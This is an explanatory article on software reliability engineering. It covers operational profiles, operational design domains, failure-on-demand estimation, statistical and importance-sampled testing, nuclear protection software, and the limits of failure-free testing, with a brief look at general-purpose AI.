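# Operational profiles, operational design domains and what testing can certify

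## Why a test result holds only for stated conditions of use

An operational profile is a probability distribution over the requests, trips or tasks that a system will meet in actual use. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system's makers designed it to operate. The first term comes from software reliability engineering, which measures how often programs fail, and the second comes from automated driving. Engineers need both because a test covers only the cases that somebody tried, while a buyer or regulator wants to know about future cases.

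Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, point out that all but the most trivial programs have many orders of magnitude more distinct input combinations than anyone could test. They add that an input the program handles correctly may differ by a single bit from one it gets wrong, so success on neighbouring cases does not guarantee success on the case between them. Testers therefore have to work from a sample, and a sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from.

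### The basic terms

Suppose a program reads the amount due from scanned invoices and enters it in a company's accounts. Each invoice is one *demand*, an occasion when the system has to act. What counts as one demand depends on the system. For a reactor's shutdown software it is one call to shut down, for an automated car it may be a trip, and for a flight controller it may be a long run of sensor readings. Assessors have to choose the unit before they measure anything, because a failure rate per message is a different quantity from a failure rate per conversation.

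A *failure* is an occasion on which the system does not deliver the required service. In this example, that means recording a wrong amount in the accounts. A *fault* is a defect that causes a failure when some demand activates it. If the program treats every comma as a thousands separator, that fault can go years without causing a failure, until a German supplier bills the company for 250,00 euros and the program records a debt of 25,000.

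The procedure that decides whether an output was a failure is called the *oracle*. Here, a clerk might compare each entry with the paper invoice. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, warn that real oracles sometimes pass wrong outputs and reject correct ones. If the clerk overlooks one wrong entry in five, the measured failure rate will be a fifth too low, however many invoices the company tests.

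Whether a program of this sort will fail in use is a matter of probability, even though it gives the same answer every time it reads the same invoice. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the uncertainty arises because nobody knows which demands will arrive next or which of the untried ones would cause a failure. The operational profile describes which demands are likely to arrive, and it can differ a great deal between users of identical software. They note that the profiles of operating systems vary so much that users perceive very different reliabilities.

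### The probability of failure on demand

Write Q(x) for the probability that the next demand is x. Write F(x) for an indicator that equals 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, give the probability of failure on demand as

**pfd = Σ Q(x) · F(x)**, summed over all demands x.

The sum is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails. Q describes how the system is used, and F describes how the software performs against its requirements, so a change in either can change the result. If the system's output varies from run to run on the same input, F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the formula is otherwise unchanged.

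In practice nobody knows all the values of F, so testers estimate the sum by drawing demands at random with the probabilities Q, running the program on them and taking the proportion of failures. According to Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, this simple estimate assumes independent draws from one unchanging profile, a fixed configuration that returns to the same starting state before each demand, and an accurate oracle.

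Assessors usually can't list every individual demand, so they group demands into kinds. If a share Qₖ of demands is of kind k, and the system fails on a fraction rₖ of them, then pfd = Σ Qₖ · rₖ. Suppose the invoice program misreads 1 in 1,000 printed invoices, 1 in 100 photographed ones and 1 in 5 handwritten ones, and two companies install the same version.

| Kind of invoice | Failure rate | Share at company A | Contribution at A | Share at company B | Contribution at B |
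|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 0.001 | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Photographed | 0.01 | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Handwritten | 0.2 | 1% | 0.20% | 20% | 4.00% |
| **All invoices** | | | **0.38%** | | **4.35%** |

Company B sees more than eleven times as many failures as company A, although both use the same software. Over a batch of 100 independent invoices, company A has about a 68 per cent chance of no wrong entries, and company B about 1 per cent. A test with equal numbers of each kind of invoice would give a failure rate of 7.0 per cent, which is correct for that test but does not match the rate at either company. A mismatch between the demands in testing and the demands in use is called *distribution shift*.

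How much a repair helps also depends on the operational profile. If the developer halves the failure rate on handwriting, company A's overall failure rate falls from 0.38 to 0.28 per cent, a change its clerks may never notice, while company B's falls from 4.35 to 2.35 per cent.

Grouping inputs into broad kinds makes a profile easy to estimate, but it can hide differences that affect the program's performance. For example, the rate for handwritten invoices is an average over neat and untidy handwriting, so it applies to both companies only if their suppliers write about equally neatly.

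### Testing to find faults and testing to measure

In *debug testing*, testers look for faults so that programmers can remove them. They choose the cases they think most likely to cause trouble, such as extreme values, heavy loads or code that no earlier test has reached. In *acceptance testing*, also called operational or statistical testing, they draw cases as they would arise in use and estimate how often the system will fail. With the program above, a debug tester who runs 1,000 handwritten invoices should expect about 200 failures, while an acceptance tester who runs 1,000 invoices in company A's proportions should expect about 4. The debug tester learns far more about what to repair, but only the acceptance tester can estimate how often the program will fail for company A. Frankl and colleagues point out that when testers don't choose cases by the operational profile, the chance of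 hitting a failure in testing has no necessary relation to the chance in operation.

Debug results can still contribute to a measurement if the testers know how they chose their cases. The 200 failures in 1,000 give a good estimate of the failure rate for handwriting, which the assessor can then weight by handwriting's 1 per cent share at company A. Zhao describes this kind of reweighting and notes that it cannot replace observations of demands that nobody tested.

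Programmers have argued for decades about a separate question, whether debug testing or acceptance testing leaves the better program. Frankl and colleagues compared them using a simple model. Suppose the program has one *failure region*, a set of failing inputs that a single repair would fix. Each demand in ordinary use hits the region with probability q, as does each acceptance test, while each debug test hits it with probability d. If the region is perfectly repaired once a test hits it, the expected probability of failure after T tests is q(1 − d)ᵀ under debug testing and q(1 − q)ᵀ under acceptance testing. Debug testing therefore gives the better result exactly when d is larger than q, meaning that tests aimed at suspected weaknesses are more likely to hit the region than inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. With q at 0.001, d at 0.01 and 200 tests, the expected failure probability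 is about 0.00013 after debug testing and 0.00082 after acceptance testing.

When a program has several failure regions of different sizes, debug testing may find many that users would hardly ever meet and miss one that they meet every week. Frankl and colleagues found that either debug testing or operational testing can deliver the more reliable program, depending on the case.

### Why the number of bugs does not measure reliability

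In a 1984 study of nine widely used IBM software products, E. N. Adams showed that faults can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Adams classified faults by how long, on average, the software would run before each one caused a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the data and add each class's share of a typical user's failures.

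| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of all faults | Share of failures users meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years of running. Some sources, including *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), give a figure of over 60 per cent, but that is the share of the two rarest classes together. The most failure-prone 1.4 per cent of the faults produced more than half of the failures. The proportions barely varied across the nine products.

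A team could therefore repair most of the faults in such a product without its users noticing any improvement. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years of running, on average, prevents 100/5,000, or 0.02, failures per year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 per year, ten times as many.

Cobb and Mills calculated from these data that testing by expected use raises the average time to failure 21 times as effectively as coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the code. Some caution is warranted because they assumed that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one, and because they were advocating a development method built around testing by expected use. The skew in Adams's data does not depend on their assumption.

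Another weakness of bug counts is that a program has no definite number of bugs. Frankl and colleagues observe that programmers usually identify a fault by the change that removed a failure, and that different programmers would make different changes. If someone changes five places in the code to stop one failure, the records may show five faults. Failures are better defined, since anyone with the specification can check whether an output met it.

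### A set of conditions and a distribution over it

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is permitted to operate. A carmaker might state that its system drives only on motorways, by day, below 100 kilometres an hour, in dry weather or light rain. Standards bodies have agreed lists of the attributes that such a statement should cover. The statement does not include how often it will rain. An operational profile would, because it assigns probabilities to what happens within the domain. Zhao and colleagues describe an ODD as being like an operational profile without the distribution.

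Suppose the makers of the invoice program declare a domain of printed, photographed and handwritten invoices. Both companies fall within it, and so does a company that receives only handwritten invoices. From the domain and the three failure rates, an assessor can conclude only that the probability of failure is between 0.1 and 20 per cent. To calculate a figure such as 0.38 per cent, the assessor also needs the share of each type of invoice a company receives, which the domain does not specify.

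Some claims need only the domain. A proof that the software never fails on any permitted input would hold for every mix of inputs, and a worst-case figure, such as the 20 per cent, holds for every mix of the three kinds as long as the failure rate within each kind does not change. But testing seldom yields such a proof, and the worst-case figure is often too high to be useful. Any claim about how often a system will fail in service needs a profile, or at least defensible limits on one. Makers can choose a domain and build the system to refuse everything outside it, but the profile depends on the weather and how people use the system. Two fleets of identical cars, one in a desert city and one on a wet coast, can share a domain and have quite different failure rates.

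An *operating envelope* is any stated limit on where a system may act, what it may act on and which permissions it may use. An operational design domain (ODD) is the kind of operating envelope used for automated vehicles and similar machines.

### Reliability, safety and security

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. A car that keeps pulling over for no reason is unreliable but may be safe. A car can also be reliable and dangerous if it correctly follows a bad specification. For this reason, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 restricts "probability of failure on demand" to dangerous failures of a safety function.

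Security concerns protection against threats, including deliberate attack. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) associates it with confidentiality, availability and integrity. An operational profile of ordinary customers is a poor guide to security because attackers choose their demands. A fraudster who discovers that the invoice program often fails on handwriting will send only handwritten invoices, and company A's 0.38 per cent will not apply to them.

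### The question for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI means models, such as large language models, that can do many kinds of task and were not built for one in particular. Zhao holds that the concepts of reliability engineering still apply to them, since a language model is software, but that the modelling becomes much harder. The same model may draft a letter for one person and check a proof for the next. When it works as an *agent*, pursuing a task over many steps with tools that act on its surroundings, a single demand can be a whole research project, including research on AI itself. It is unclear whether anyone can state which demands such a system will meet, and how often, in a form that stays true long enough for a test result to apply.

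## How an operational profile is built and tested against

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and two colleagues introduced the operational profile in a 1987 book on software reliability. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) explains that they wanted tests to be realistic enough for the measured reliability to hold in real use. Musa's 1993 article, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, sets out a procedure for estimating a profile. The procedure divides use more finely at each step, from customers to users, system modes, functions and finally operations, and assigns each part its share of total use.

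### From customers to operations

In *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, Musa (1999) illustrates the result with Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers phone in and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the system forwards their voice and fax calls there. If nobody answers a voice call, the system tries any pager the subscriber has, then voice mail. The customer and user shares in the steps below are invented, but they lead to one of Musa's published probabilities.

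The analyst first groups customers (whoever buys the system) by how they will use it. Sales records and marketing forecasts give each group's expected share of use. For example, business subscribers might receive 70 per cent of the voice calls and private households 30 per cent.

The next step is to identify the system's users, who are often not the people who bought it. A firm may pay for Fone Follower, but its employees enter the phone numbers and the telephone company's staff add and delete subscribers. Staff numbers, interviews and records of earlier products show how much each group will use the system. If firms account for 70 per cent of voice calls and households for 30 per cent, and pager owners receive 65 per cent of the calls at firms and 25 per cent of those at households, then their share of all voice calls is 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.53.

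A system mode, such as busy daytime traffic or recovery after a breakdown, is a way of running the system that has its own mix of tasks. Traffic logs and maintenance schedules show how much of the work falls in each mode. Testers treat the modes separately partly because a task that succeeds on an idle system may fail on an overloaded one.

Within each mode, the analyst lists the functions, which are the tasks users want done. The analyst needs only the requirements for this, so the work can begin before anyone has designed the program. The frequency of each function comes from logs of an earlier release, records of the same work done by hand or, if neither exists, estimates. Splitting a function makes sense when the program will handle its variants differently. For instance, forwarding a voice call takes different steps depending on whether the subscriber has a pager and whether anyone answers.

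Finally, the analyst maps the functions on to operations, the tasks the finished program carries out. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when complete. One function may need several operations, and designers add some that no user requested, such as auditing the database of phone numbers. For a new product, the analyst estimates the final probabilities from the earlier steps. For a new release, they can count operations in the field. If voice calls make up 74 per cent of Fone Follower's operations, 53 per cent of them go to pager owners, and someone answers 44 per cent of those without a page, then the probability of a voice call to a pager owner being answered without a page is 0.74 × 0.53 × 0.44, or about 0.17. Musa's full table follows.

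| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after a page | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, page not answered | 0.10 |
| Entry of a phone number | 0.10 |
| Audit of part of the phone-number database | 0.009 |
| Adding a subscriber | 0.0005 |
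| Deleting a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recovery from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Musa also recommends the table to managers, who can use it to drop operations that hardly anyone would use, or to release the most-used operations first and leave the rest for a later version.

### Drawing the test cases

To draw a test case, a generator picks a random number between 0 and 1 and adds up the probabilities from the top of the table until the total passes that number. A number below 0.18 gives an answered voice call to a subscriber without a pager, and a number between 0.52 and 0.67 gives a fax.

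The generator must then fill in the details, such as the length of the fax, the time of day and the number of other calls in progress. These details have to fit together. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program for hospital records, where 45 per cent of patients are male and 10 per cent are pregnant. A generator that draws the two attributes independently will make 4.5 per cent of its test patients pregnant men. Testers therefore need the probabilities of combinations. They can write these down as formulas or tables, or use a process that produces realistic combinations, such as a simulator of the system's surroundings or a recording of real traffic.

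Recordings are useful when a new program replaces an old one, because testers can feed both programs the same inputs and investigate every difference in their outputs, using the old program as an oracle. But a plant under new control software may behave differently from the plant in the recordings, and there may be very few recordings of rare events. For example, the logs of a plant that has needed ten emergency shutdowns provide only ten test cases for shutdown.

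Earlier demands can also affect later ones. A telephone exchange keeps records of busy lines and bills, and each call changes them. Littlewood and Strigini explain that setting up a realistic internal state before every test call would take too long, so testers run the exchange under simulated traffic for long periods and treat calls far apart in time as practically independent. Musa separates feature tests, which run each case on its own, from load tests, which run all the cases together under field conditions. Load tests are closer to what subscribers will experience.

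Testers can check the generator with standard statistics, for example by comparing the number of faxes it produced with the number the profile predicts. This can reveal a faulty generator, but not whether real subscribers will send that many faxes.

### Markov usage models

A table of operations leaves out the order in which people do things, and some failures occur only after a particular sequence. To capture that order, Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, describe a Markov usage model. The modeller lists the states of use and marks which states can follow each one. For a lorry's cruise control, the states might include "off", "on and accelerating" and "on and coasting". The modeller then gives each permitted step a probability, taken from field data, interviews or user guides. Where there is no information,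 Poore and Trammell suggest making all the permitted steps from a state equally likely. This avoids false precision, but the resulting test measures reliability for a user who chooses at random, which few real users do.

Suppose that a Fone Follower subscriber always begins by entering a number and then continues with these probabilities:

| Current action | Next: enter a number | Next: review the list | Next: hang up |
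|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a number | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reviewing the list | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generator starts with the first entry and picks each next action from the current row until the subscriber hangs up. Each complete sequence is one test case. The sequence "enter, enter, review, enter, hang up" has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.016, so it should occur about 16 times in 1,000 test calls. Because the subscriber can repeat actions, this small table describes an unlimited number of sequences.

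The model also gives the frequency of each action. Let E be the expected number of entries in a call and R the expected number of reviews. Then E = 1 + 0.4E + 0.5R and R = 0.4E, which gives E = 2.5 and R = 1. Entries make up 71 per cent of the combined total. Poore and Trammell recommend going over such figures with customers and users before testing, and note that surprises are common. Parts of a system that seemed unimportant may get heavy use, while parts that took much of the development budget may get little.

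The main restriction is that the next step depends only on the current state. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of a fully depressed brake pedal. The driver's next action depends on whether the car is waiting at a traffic light or slowing down quickly. The modeller can split the state in two, but each split makes the model larger and adds probabilities to estimate.

### Oversampling rare demands

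Random selection seldom picks the rarest operations in a profile like Fone Follower's. A set of 10,000 randomly selected test cases has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a recovery from a hardware failure, although a failed recovery could affect every subscriber.

In *stratified sampling*, testers divide the demands into classes and fix the number of tests for each. Musa sets these numbers in proportion to use, giving fax calls 15 per cent of Fone Follower's test cases. This guarantees fax calls their share, but rare classes still get very few tests. Testers can instead give a rare class more than its share and correct for it in the calculation.

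Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which 1 per cent of demands belong to a troublesome class, the program fails on a tenth of that class, and it never fails on anything else. The true probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. With 1,000 tests to spend, the tester could split them in either of these ways:

| | In proportion to use | Rare class oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the rare class | 10 | 100 |
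| Tests from all other demands | 990 | 900 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of seeing no failures | 35% | under 0.01% |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.00095 | 0.00030 |

With oversampling, dividing the ten failures by all 1,000 tests gives a failure rate of 1 per cent, which is ten times too high. The correct rate is 0.1 per cent, found by multiplying the rare class's failure rate, 10 out of 100, by its 1 per cent share of use, as with the handwritten invoices. For the same number of tests, the typical error of this estimate is about a third of what it would be under the proportional plan.

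*Importance sampling* applies the same correction to each test separately. Let T(x) be the probability of demand x in testing, while Q(x) is still its probability in use and F(x) still marks a failure. After n tests on demands x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is

**estimated pfd = (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · Q(xᵢ)/T(xᵢ)**

In the example, a failure in the rare class counts as 0.01/0.10, or 0.1 of a failure, and any failure elsewhere would count as 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten failures in the rare class again give 10 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.001. The generator must give every demand that can occur in use some chance of appearing. With a Markov model, testers can raise the probabilities of steps that lead to the part of the program they want to examine. Poore and Trammell suggest doing this for recently changed parts.

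Oversampling helps only if the testers are right about which demands are likely to fail. If the failures had been among the ordinary demands, the second plan would have used 90 tests on the wrong demands. Littlewood and Strigini warn that, according to research, many common hunches about which parts of a program are risky are misleading. They think it may be best to keep the profile unchanged when a team expects its program to pass every test.

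Reweighting also treats all failures as equally serious. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a separate, stricter reliability requirement for demands on which a failure would be dangerous. This requirement determines how many tests those demands need.

### Results and costs in industry

Littlewood and Strigini cite Musa's report that, in AT&T's International DEFINITY telephone system, 20 per cent of the operations made up 90 per cent of the use, and 20 per cent of the faults caused 95 per cent of the failures. The team tested the high-use operations first. Compared with the previous major release, customers reported a tenth as many problems and maintenance cost a tenth as much. System testing took half as long, and the time to introduce a new product fell by 30 per cent.

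It is hard to say how much of this came from the operational profile, because the team also used other quality methods and nobody built the same release without a profile for comparison. Musa was also the method's leading advocate. Testing the busiest operations first plausibly helped, since use was concentrated in them and a fault there would affect customers often.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center came closer to an experiment by comparing a traditional approach with two that used statistical testing for acceptance. According to Littlewood and Strigini, both of these roughly halved the testing effort. One left about as many defects per line as the traditional approach, and the other left fewer. But each approach was used on only two projects, and the approaches also differed in how much testing the developers did themselves. Defect counts are also a weak measure of reliability because,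 as Adams's data showed, defects differ greatly in how often they cause failures.

Building a profile takes fairly little effort. Musa's estimates, again relayed by Littlewood and Strigini, range from one person-week to one person-year. An average project, with ten developers working for 18 months on 100,000 lines of code, needs about two person-months, or roughly 1 per cent of the developers' time. *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, also puts the cost of the whole method at about 1 per cent of a project, rising to about 10 per cent for medium-sized projects when automated testing is included. According to the slides, profiles are often "best guesses", especially for new products.

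Accounts differ on how widely companies adopted these methods. In 1999, Musa called software reliability engineering a widespread practice, citing a survey in which half of Microsoft's development groups had applied it. Poore and Trammell wrote that same year that the statistical methods they described were not in widespread use, but they covered more methods, including Markov models.

### The Sizewell B protection software

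The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, uses software to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. The software's probability of failure on demand had to be no more than 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test with the same target for an unnamed reactor. They explain that the target was fairly modest because the plant had other defences, including a simple secondary system that used no software.

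Littlewood and Wright define a demand as a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, in which the system must shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, list typical causes of a demand, such as loss of coolant, pump failure or control rod failure. Each cause produces its own pattern of changes in temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux, so each test case is a series of readings over time.

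Engineers couldn't cause thousands of real emergencies, so they used a computer model of the plant. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that such a model must produce readings that the plant could have produced, and must produce them with the right probabilities. They show how to add random variation to an existing plant model so that it imitates the distribution of demands in operation.

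The engineers tested the final version of the software on 5,000 simulated demands. Bishop and Povyakalo report that this supported the claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 99 per cent confidence. That level of confidence requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. The plant simulator and test equipment were expensive, but licensing required them anyway, and Littlewood and Strigini say the statistical part added little to the cost.

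This system was unusually suitable for statistical testing. Engineers could list the kinds of emergency and use physics to simulate how each would develop. The system reset after each shutdown, so one test did not affect the next. Every test simulated an emergency that required a shutdown, which made the results easy to judge but meant the tests could not show how often the software would shut down a healthy reactor. The testers had the hardware for only one component, so applying the result to the whole system requires a further argument about how the components work together.

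Sources disagree about whether the regulator required the test. Bishop and Povyakalo describe it as part of a programme the regulator demanded. Littlewood and Wright, who do not name their reactor, say the utility volunteered the demonstration and licensing did not depend on it. British regulators now recommend statistical testing for such systems. A University of Bristol case study of its own researchers' influence, *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, quotes a 2017 plan to run 50,000 tests on the protection system for the Hinkley Point C power station.

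### Products with many profiles

Office software has none of these advantages. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1997 that it makes no sense to speak of "the" operational profile for many applications, such as word processors and spreadsheets. The RIT slides give a word processor profile of 1,000 text insertions, 25 saves and 6 cut-and-paste operations per session. That might suit someone drafting a letter, but an editor rearranging another person's report could cut and paste hundreds of times and type very little.

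A profile averaged over all users may describe none of them. Suppose that 900 people use a word processor only for plain text, and it fails on 1 in 10,000 of their commands. Another 100 people work mostly with tables and footnotes, and it fails on 100 in 10,000 of theirs. If everyone gives the same number of commands, the average is about 11 failures per 10,000, which is far from either group's rate. A support department can still use the average to predict the total number of complaints, but a buyer needs the figure for their own kind of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that testing each profile separately gives far more information at a correspondingly higher cost.

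Separate profiles work only if the developers know what users will do. According to Littlewood and Strigini, predictions made before release are often wrong for interactive systems, because users put new functions to uses the designers did not foresee. A new function can also change how often people use the old ones.

Logs from an earlier version contain no data on new functions, and trials with a prototype can mislead too. If a convenient function is missing or awkward to use in the prototype, people in the trial will use it little or not at all, and the profile will assign it a low probability even though people use it constantly in the finished product.

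## How much reliability failure-free testing can show

A program can pass every test and still contain faults that the sampled demands did not activate, even if the oracle never makes a mistake and the testers know the operational profile exactly, so that each test case is as likely in testing as in use. The more tests the program passes, the less often those faults could plausibly cause failures.

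### The 3/p rule

A program that fails on a proportion p of demands has a 1 − p chance of passing one test. If the tests are independent, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n of them. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below p, an assessor needs enough tests that a program failing at rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

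The number of failure-free tests needed for 95 per cent confidence is close to 3/p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claimed limit on the probability of failure | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
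| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The confidence level is a property of the test. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95 per cent confidence means software worse than the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The probability that a particular program meets the target is different, because it also depends on how good the program was likely to be before testing.

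A program that is better than the target can still fail the test. One that fails on 1 in 2,000 demands has half the target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, a program would need to fail less than once in 58,000 demands. An assessor can allow for one failure by running about 4,740 tests instead.

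### When tests are not independent

Tests are independent if the result of one does not change the chance of failure on the next. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a reactor's shutdown system, which resets between demands, but less so when one demand leads into another. An aircraft flying through a storm sends its software a long series of similar readings, so if one reading causes a failure, the next may well cause one too. Failures then come in clusters with long gaps between them, and a whole test can fall within a gap and produce no failures.

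Salako and Zhao use a model with two quantities: the probability of failure x and the probability r that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of passing n tests in a row is

**(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹**

If r equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. With x at 0.001 and r at 0.9, the program has a 74 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests, rather than the 5 per cent for independent tests, and the assessor would need about 30,000 tests to make the same claim. If r is 1, every test gives the same result as the first, so further tests add nothing. A program that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

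Conservative Bayesian methods let assessors include their doubts about whether tests are independent in the reliability calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses these methods to show that the effect of these doubts ranges from negligible to too large to ignore.

### An even chance of as much again

A buyer may want to know how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer this for a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that such a system runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt).

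Their method is Bayesian: it represents the assessor's uncertainty about λ as a probability distribution and updates that distribution as evidence arrives. To represent ignorance, they start by giving every positive value of λ equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, they multiply each weight by e^(−λt₀), the chance of that result at that rate. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the distribution t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

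**∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. The result is consistent with the 3/p rule, because the same distribution gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting point is unrealistic, because few engineers would think a failure rate of a thousand an hour as plausible as one of nearly zero. They therefore repeat the calculation for assessors who have some faith in the system. Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but there is time to test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the assessor must start with a 46 per cent belief that the system will last a million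 hours for a failure-free test to raise that belief to 50 per cent.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

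An assessor with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability would have to see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to give it an even chance of lasting another billion. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, the 3/p rule requires three billion failure-free hours. Testing can still take too long even when many copies run at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If a system only just met it, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

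The official aviation figure excluded software faults. DO-178B, the certification guidance for airliner software, set no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters had too little confidence in the available methods of estimating them. It recommended good development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that nobody has shown that those practices produce software reliable enough to meet the target.

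### Repairing faults as testing goes on

Developers usually repair a program when it fails a test, so it tends to become more reliable during testing. A *reliability growth model* fits a trend to the times between failures and uses it to estimate the latest version's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to test data from a command-and-control system. The figures below are in seconds of running time.

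| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Nearly 21 hours of testing and repair produced a program that would run for less than 18 minutes, on average, before failing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns throughout their work. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, as one would expect from Adams's data. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one prevents fewer failures.

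Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how far such a trend would have to continue to reach aviation levels. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of its failure rates and extended it to the level a flight controller would need if it handled ten inputs a second. The line reached that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

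Even these figures assume that the trend continues and that every repair works. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that earlier failures provide no evidence about the latest repair. For a safety-critical system, Littlewood suggests counting only the failure-free tests since the last change.

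### Several versions of the same program

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output on which most of them agree. With three versions, the system can fail only if at least two fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p and their failures are independent, this happens with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p². Three versions that each fail once in a million runs would then give a system that fails about three times in a trillion. Testers would need to demonstrate only the one-in-a-million rate for each version, which is far easier than demonstrating the system's rate directly.

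Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had been tested several million times. All 27 versions were right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs, and six never failed.

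If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed. Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared angles by comparing their cosines, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Versions from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher is unlikely to explain this. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one application, and the programs were short.

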